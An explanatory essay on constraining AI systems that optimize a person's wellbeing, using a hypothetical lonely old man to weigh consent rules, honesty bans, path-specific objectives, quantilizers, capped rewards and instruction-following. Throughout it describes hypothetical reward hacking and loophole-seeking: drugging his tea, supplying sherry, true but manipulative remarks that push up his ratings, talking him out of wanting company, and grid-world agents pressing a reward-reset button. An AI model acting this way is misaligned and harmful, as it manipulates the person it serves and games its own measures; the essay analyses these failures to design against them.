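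The waking interval is meant to produce a better judge, someone who remembers the implant but is no longer under its influence. His answer can depend on how long the interval lasts. Suppose his considered opposition to going back has a strength of 3, and his craving starts at 8 and halves every ten days. After ten days the craving is 4 and he says yes. After twenty days it is 2 and he says no. Whoever sets the length of the interval can therefore choose the answer, so the clinic should set it before the trial begins.

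A longer interval isn't always better, because memories of pleasure fade too, and a man who says no after a year may have forgotten how good it was. The clinic would have trouble telling whether his craving or his memory had faded. It could reduce this problem by recording, during the trial, how much he enjoys each day separately from how much he wants the next one. If his enjoyment stayed high, a later refusal might be partly forgetfulness, though it might equally come from caring about other things. If his enjoyment fell while his wanting rose, the clinic would have reason to doubt a later yes.

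The protocol also assumes that people can try the implant and stop. Slate Star Codex (2015) leaves open whether anyone could design a mind that wireheads a few times and feels no compulsion to continue. For a human brain, the answer presumably depends on the device. If the 30-day trial left the old man with a craving that never faded, it would be irreversible even though the clinic could remove the implant.

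If he still says yes after 60 days, with good records of his enjoyment and no sign of a craving, it is hard to think of better evidence of his wishes. An AI that still refused would have to claim that a life on the implant is bad for him whatever he thinks, or that it has no duty to provide one. Granting him a year seems right to me only in the sense that the objections to a permanent implant no longer apply.

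At the end of that year, though, the clinic may have to switch off the man's implant while he begs it not to. Its authority comes from the agreement he made while the implant was off. He might then ask why his earlier self can order the clinic to wake him but can't order it never to wake him. Mill would answer that waking him restores his choices, whereas the other order would take them away for good.

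## Constraints on an AI that promotes wellbeing

The clinic's timer wakes the old man whether or not waking him raises anybody's score. Waking him is a constraint, a condition that a plan must meet before its score counts. A penalty is weaker because a large enough gain can outweigh it. Over ten years, an implant that keeps his daily score at 10 instead of 7 adds almost 11,000 points, so a maximizer would accept a 1,000-point penalty and operate. A constraint against the operation would rule it out however many points it added.

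Designers can add constraints against each shortcut: faking the signs of happiness, acting on the brain, changing desires and changing beliefs. Most constraints stop one of these much better than the others.

### Consent before acting on his brain or body

Suppose the household AI may not use any drug, device or operation on the old man unless he has agreed to that particular thing. This rule stops the AI from drugging his tea or implanting a device while he sleeps. It needs an exception for emergencies in which he can't consent, such as when the AI finds him unconscious, but hospitals have long used such an exception.

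A rule requiring formal consent before an AI changes a person's brain has to name drugs and devices, because a pleasant lunch changes the brain too. Wherever the designers draw the line, the AI can use whatever falls just short of it. Suppose the AI orders a man's shopping and maximizes the happiness rating he gives at nine each evening. If sherry counts as food, the AI will discover that a large glass at six raises his rating by half a point, and it will keep him supplied. Counting sherry as a drug would mean counting coffee as one too, so he would have to give formal consent to coffee at breakfast. A human carer can manage without a definition because she isn't looking for the strongest thing the rules let her serve.

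The rule also doesn't restrict conversation, so the AI can still influence what he wants and believes. And it can get his consent by neglecting him until he asks for the implant.

### No false impressions

A ban on deception prevents the AI from faking a call from the son or letters from the dead card partner. The consent rule depends on this ban, because agreeing to "something to help you sleep" means little if the pill does something else.

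An AI can do harm with true remarks. For example, it could truthfully tell a man that the soup at his lunch club is thin, and that his daughter frets when his happiness rating drops below 8. A rule against creating false impressions, like Anthropic's, would prohibit the remark about the soup if the AI never mentioned how much the members laugh. It would allow the remark about his daughter, which leaves him with an accurate belief and a reason to enter a false rating.

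### Removing the reward for changing him

Engineers could also build an AI that gains nothing by changing a person's desires. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to do this for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Its example is a person's political beliefs. Few designers would want to list the beliefs a recommender should encourage, but a recommender rewarded for clicks may gain by changing those beliefs.

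Their method counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part:

1. The designers separate the delicate part, here the old man's desires, from everything else.
2. They choose a default, such as the AI doing nothing, and estimate how his desires would develop under it.
3. They score each action as if his desires had developed in that way, whatever the action would really do to them.

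With invented ratings, the scores look like this:

| Plan | Rated by the man he becomes | Rated by the man he would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him as he is | 3 | 3 |
| Get him to the lunch club | 7 | 7 |
| Persuade him that people are tiresome | 10 | 3 |

An ordinary maximizer uses the values in the middle column, so it persuades him. An AI with a path-specific objective uses the last column, which evaluates persuasion as leaving him alone while he still wants company.

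Farquhar and colleagues tried the idea on a simple agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay where he is, so it gives the short way no value and takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, if the old man takes up chess by himself, the AI can buy him a board.

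A path-specific objective removes an AI's incentive to change a person, but the AI may still change them by accident. The method is safe only if accidental influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People may not be that stable. In the researchers' simulated recommender, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in taste with no real loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A household AI could play bus documentaries every evening because a man likes them, and he could lose the habit of company even though the AI gains nothing from that.

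The designers also need to know what he would have wanted otherwise. They generally can't learn this from experiments when effects build up over several steps, so they need a good simulation of him or some strong assumptions. Carroll and colleagues class the method with objectives that rely on a person's natural development. Under such objectives, the AI has no incentive to interest him in gardening either.

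Choosing what counts as delicate is harder still. If the designers include only his desires, the AI can gain by drugging him or lying to him. If they add his beliefs, it gains nothing by lying to him, but also nothing by telling him that his old colleagues ask after him. If they add his mood, it has no incentive to help, because lunch raises his rating by improving his mood.

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and proposes limits on that influence. One caps the total conflict over time between a person's passing wants and deeper commitments. Another caps how far the person, looking back at the end, would prefer a different course. Talking the old man out of wanting friends could satisfy both, since it would end the conflict between his shyness and his loneliness and leave him with no regrets. A limit on the total change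 the AI may make to his preferences would work better. It would catch twenty small steps toward solitude if the change were measured from the start, but it would also count a new love of gardening toward the limit.

### Only what somebody can undo

A rule that the AI may take only reversible steps would forbid a permanent implant but allow a month's trial. The rule would work less well for persuasion, because a clinic can switch off an implant on schedule, but a person persuaded to live as a recluse has to want to go back. If he is content, he may never want to, yet his condition would count as reversible because he is free to see people at any time.

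Taken strictly, a rule against irreversible actions forbids a hip replacement. It also treats doing nothing as safe, which is doubtful for a 74-year-old man who hasn't spoken to his son in two years. The rule works better for choosing between two similarly promising plans, where it favors the one the person can back out of.

### Aiming for enough

Capping the score at 7 removes the reward for pushing a person to 10. A maximizer may still choose implants if they are the easiest way to reach 7, as it could in the town of pensioners. A bounded reward can also fail during training.

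In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. A quick solution earned a reward of nearly 1. Each agent also had three artificial needs that built up over time, and it earned reward for relieving them by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. It could earn at most 0.75 this way in one attempt. Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero.

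An agent that pressed the button and ignored the task could get at most 0.75, while the best solutions that included a press or two were worth at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. Even so, only 2 of 80 training runs with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. Charging for each press helped, as 20 runs per price on the first task showed:

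| Price per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Free | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |
| No button | 20 |

When Metoyer removed the needs altogether, 11 of 20 runs learned the task, so a satisfaction signal that the agent could raise on its own was worse than having no signal.

The agents' behavior stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings on the first task they pressed the button less often than chance, so the results don't show that they learned to tamper. Their presses still collected over 90 percent of the capped reward. Metoyer's untested explanation is that this steady relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiment concerns an agent's own reward, in two small puzzles with one learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence about AI systems that serve people. But it does suggest a problem with training on capped ratings. If a remark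 about his daughter brings the old man's rating to the cap the same evening, the AI may never learn what the lunch club could do for him.

Another approach is to build an AI that doesn't always choose the highest-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers", which choose at random among the better options in a trusted set. Suppose a good home help might do any of 1,000 things for the old man this week, and the one that scores highest would seriously harm him. A maximizer would pick that one, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 100 would have a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

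Over 52 weeks, however, the chance of at least one harmful choice rises to about 41 percent. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted set comes from. If it is a record of what human carers do, it will contain few implants but many cases of carers giving people sherry or telling them white lies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that weaker optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would limit the AI's planning on every task, including harmless ones.

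### Several measures, taken later

The company could ask the old man, his daughter, a doctor and the lunch club how he is doing. If the AI adds the answers together, it has a single score again, and the 10s a drugged man gives himself can make up for a 2 from his daughter. Setting a minimum for each measure works better, because the daughter's 2 would then rule out the drug.

Extra measures of wellbeing help only if they don't all fail together. The remark about his daughter's worry raises his evening rating, but a doctor who talked to him for half an hour wouldn't be fooled. But if the AI has talked him out of wanting friends, he will sincerely tell everyone, including the doctor, that he is content. Counting how often he sees people would reveal the change, but it would also flag a man who has always preferred to be alone.

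Anderson and colleagues want developers to follow up with volunteers days or weeks after a conversation. They suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about regret and progress toward people's own goals. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate their models, and would train on the answers only where they prove valid.

That order offers some protection, because an AI trained only on tonight's conversation can't plan to change him now for a good result in spring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a test in which short-sighted training, combined with approval feedback, avoided multi-step reward hacking. But if developers always keep the version with the best spring results, they may still select for an AI that influences people in ways no version planned.

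### An assistant that follows instructions

The daughter could also leave happiness out of the AI's goal. She might tell it, "Help my father with what he asks for, and help him see people if he wants to."

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that engineers should build AI systems that follow instructions safely instead of giving them long-term goals to optimize. The essay answers a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to leave AI systems with strange goals and a superintelligence with such goals to produce a worthless world. Carlsmith accepts that even a slightly wrong long-term goal is disastrous if something powerful optimizes it hard enough, but he thinks building systems that follow instructions leaves more room for error.

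Such an AI would ask whether its next action follows the instructions and whether that action is a lie, instead of adding up future results. It wouldn't lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. If the daughter tried to switch it off, it wouldn't stop her, even though stopping her would let it keep obeying her tomorrow.

The AI could still care about the old man's wellbeing in how it carries out instructions. If he asks it to cancel the lunch-club bus for the fourth week running, it cancels the bus and mentions that he enjoyed the lunch club in March. It does not keep a happiness score that it could raise by drugging him.

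Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that seize power, but one difficulty he discusses applies here too. People will sometimes want long-term results, such as three regular friends for the old man by Christmas. An AI that pursues a result within rules may find the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to the forbidden plan that the rules still allow. Carlsmith would counter this partly by making the AI's aversion to breaking rules stronger than its motivation to reach the goal, and partly by limiting what it can do. Such limits are easy to set in the old man's flat, because the AI doesn't need the key to the medicine cabinet or the ability to imitate his daughter's voice.

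Instructions can also be bad. The daughter might type "Keep him cheerful, I don't care how," so somebody has to decide whose instructions the AI should follow and which ones it should refuse. Training on evening ratings would still reward the same shortcuts.

### Developers' rules and an opt-in mode

Anthropic and OpenAI already have such rules for their general assistants. Under Anthropic's constitution, which Carlsmith helped write, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar section on respecting real-world ties.

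These documents set out what the companies want. Anderson and colleagues propose changing the training as well, because a model trained for approval will keep pulling against rules added on top. Companies would keep their usual assistants and offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. People would opt in and choose a role for the AI:

- A concierge does what the user asks.
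- A collaborator thinks the problem through with the user.
- A coach challenges the user when it matters.

When the AI pushes back, it gives a short reason based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch roles. It watches for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or reliance on the AI for ordinary decisions. If the old man asks every night for a month whether his son is still angry, a coach might point this out and suggest the letter.

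An opt-in mode reaches only the people who choose it, and very few chose TikTok's non-personalized feed or Instagram's optional breaks. A coach might attract more people than those settings do, but the people who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to choose one, and they can leave as soon as it disagrees with them.

Anderson and colleagues call for benchmarks but report no benchmark results. They want tests that distinguish sympathy from endorsement, and conversations long enough to show whether regret or dependence grows. Developers would repeat the tests after each major update and check whether some groups of users get more flattery than others. Averages alone would not be enough, since they hid the targeting of exploitable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

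### Whether every rule invites a loophole

Bostrom's examples suggest that for each method people forbid, a maximizer will find another. Suppose 1,000 harmful plans would outscore the lunch club, and each of three independent rules catches nine in ten of them. One plan survives, and a maximizer that searches thoroughly will find it. An assistant that mostly considers what a helpful neighbor might do will probably never come across it. The objection is very strong against a powerful maximizer and much weaker against the assistants people use now, though training on ratings can lead those assistants to loopholes by trial and error.

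Some rules also prevent more than others. A duty to ask him first, truthfully, stops every method he would refuse, while a ban on touching his facial muscles stops only one. Metoyer's results suggest that designers don't always have to close a loophole completely. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 runs learned the task, even though 7 still used the button at least once per attempt. But a penalty works only if it exceeds the reward from the loophole, which can be very large for something like the implant.

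### Whether protection becomes paternalism

A company that protects people from shortcuts to happiness has to decide what counts as a shortcut, and the people it protects may disagree. For example, an old man may like being alone, want to hear that his soup is lovely, and resent an AI that comments on how he spends his evenings.

Some constraints, such as rules against drugging him without consent or telling him lies he hasn't asked for, restrict only the AI and hardly affect his choices. Others, such as a target number of visits, a coach that keeps mentioning the lunch club, or an enforced break from something he enjoys, impose somebody else's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer the objection of paternalism with choice, reversibility and openness about the AI's objectives. They concede that some paternalism remains, because default settings, labels and screen design still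 steer people, and they want those audited too.

Leaving the user alone isn't neutral either, if the alternative is an assistant trained to agree with him. Whether the AI advises him or stops him matters most. If it mentions once that he seemed happier in the weeks when he went out, gives its reason, and then does what he asks, it hasn't overridden his choice. Stopping him is much harder to justify. The best case for it is when his choice would prevent him from making later ones, such as getting a permanent implant, and even then people disagree.

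### The constraints and the lonely man

| Constraint | False signs | Brain | Desires | Beliefs | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before drugs, devices or surgery | No | Yes | No | No | Sherry, or neglect until he asks |
| No false impressions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | True remarks that push him |
| No reward for changing his desires | No | No | Mostly | No | His desires change as a side effect |
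| Only reversible steps | No | Permanent changes | Weakly | Weakly | A contented man won't ask to go back |
| Capped target | No | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | The shortcut may be the cheapest way to reach the cap |
| Several later measures, each with a minimum | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Most measures depend on what he reports |
| Instructions instead of a happiness score | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Training on ratings, and bad instructions |

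Suppose the company adopts all of these except the last, so that the AI still tries to raise a capped happiness score. The consent rule forbids the implant and the drugged tea, and the honesty rule forbids the invented call. Persuading him that people are tiresome doesn't raise the score, because the AI must score the result by the desires he would have had without the persuasion.

The remark that his daughter worries about low scores passes the first five rules. It is true, involves no drug, and leaves his desires alone, and he can go back to honest ratings whenever he likes. It may also reach the cap faster than the lunch club does. Only the later measures would reveal the problem, when the doctor or the daughter noticed that he was as lonely as before. If the company also adopts the last rule and stops training on his ratings, the AI has no reason to make the remark.

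It can then offer him the lunch club, help with a letter to his son, and a regular call with his daughter. If he turns them all down, it can ask why and perhaps offer again in the spring. His ratings may stay around 3, and an AI that follows these rules would have to accept that.
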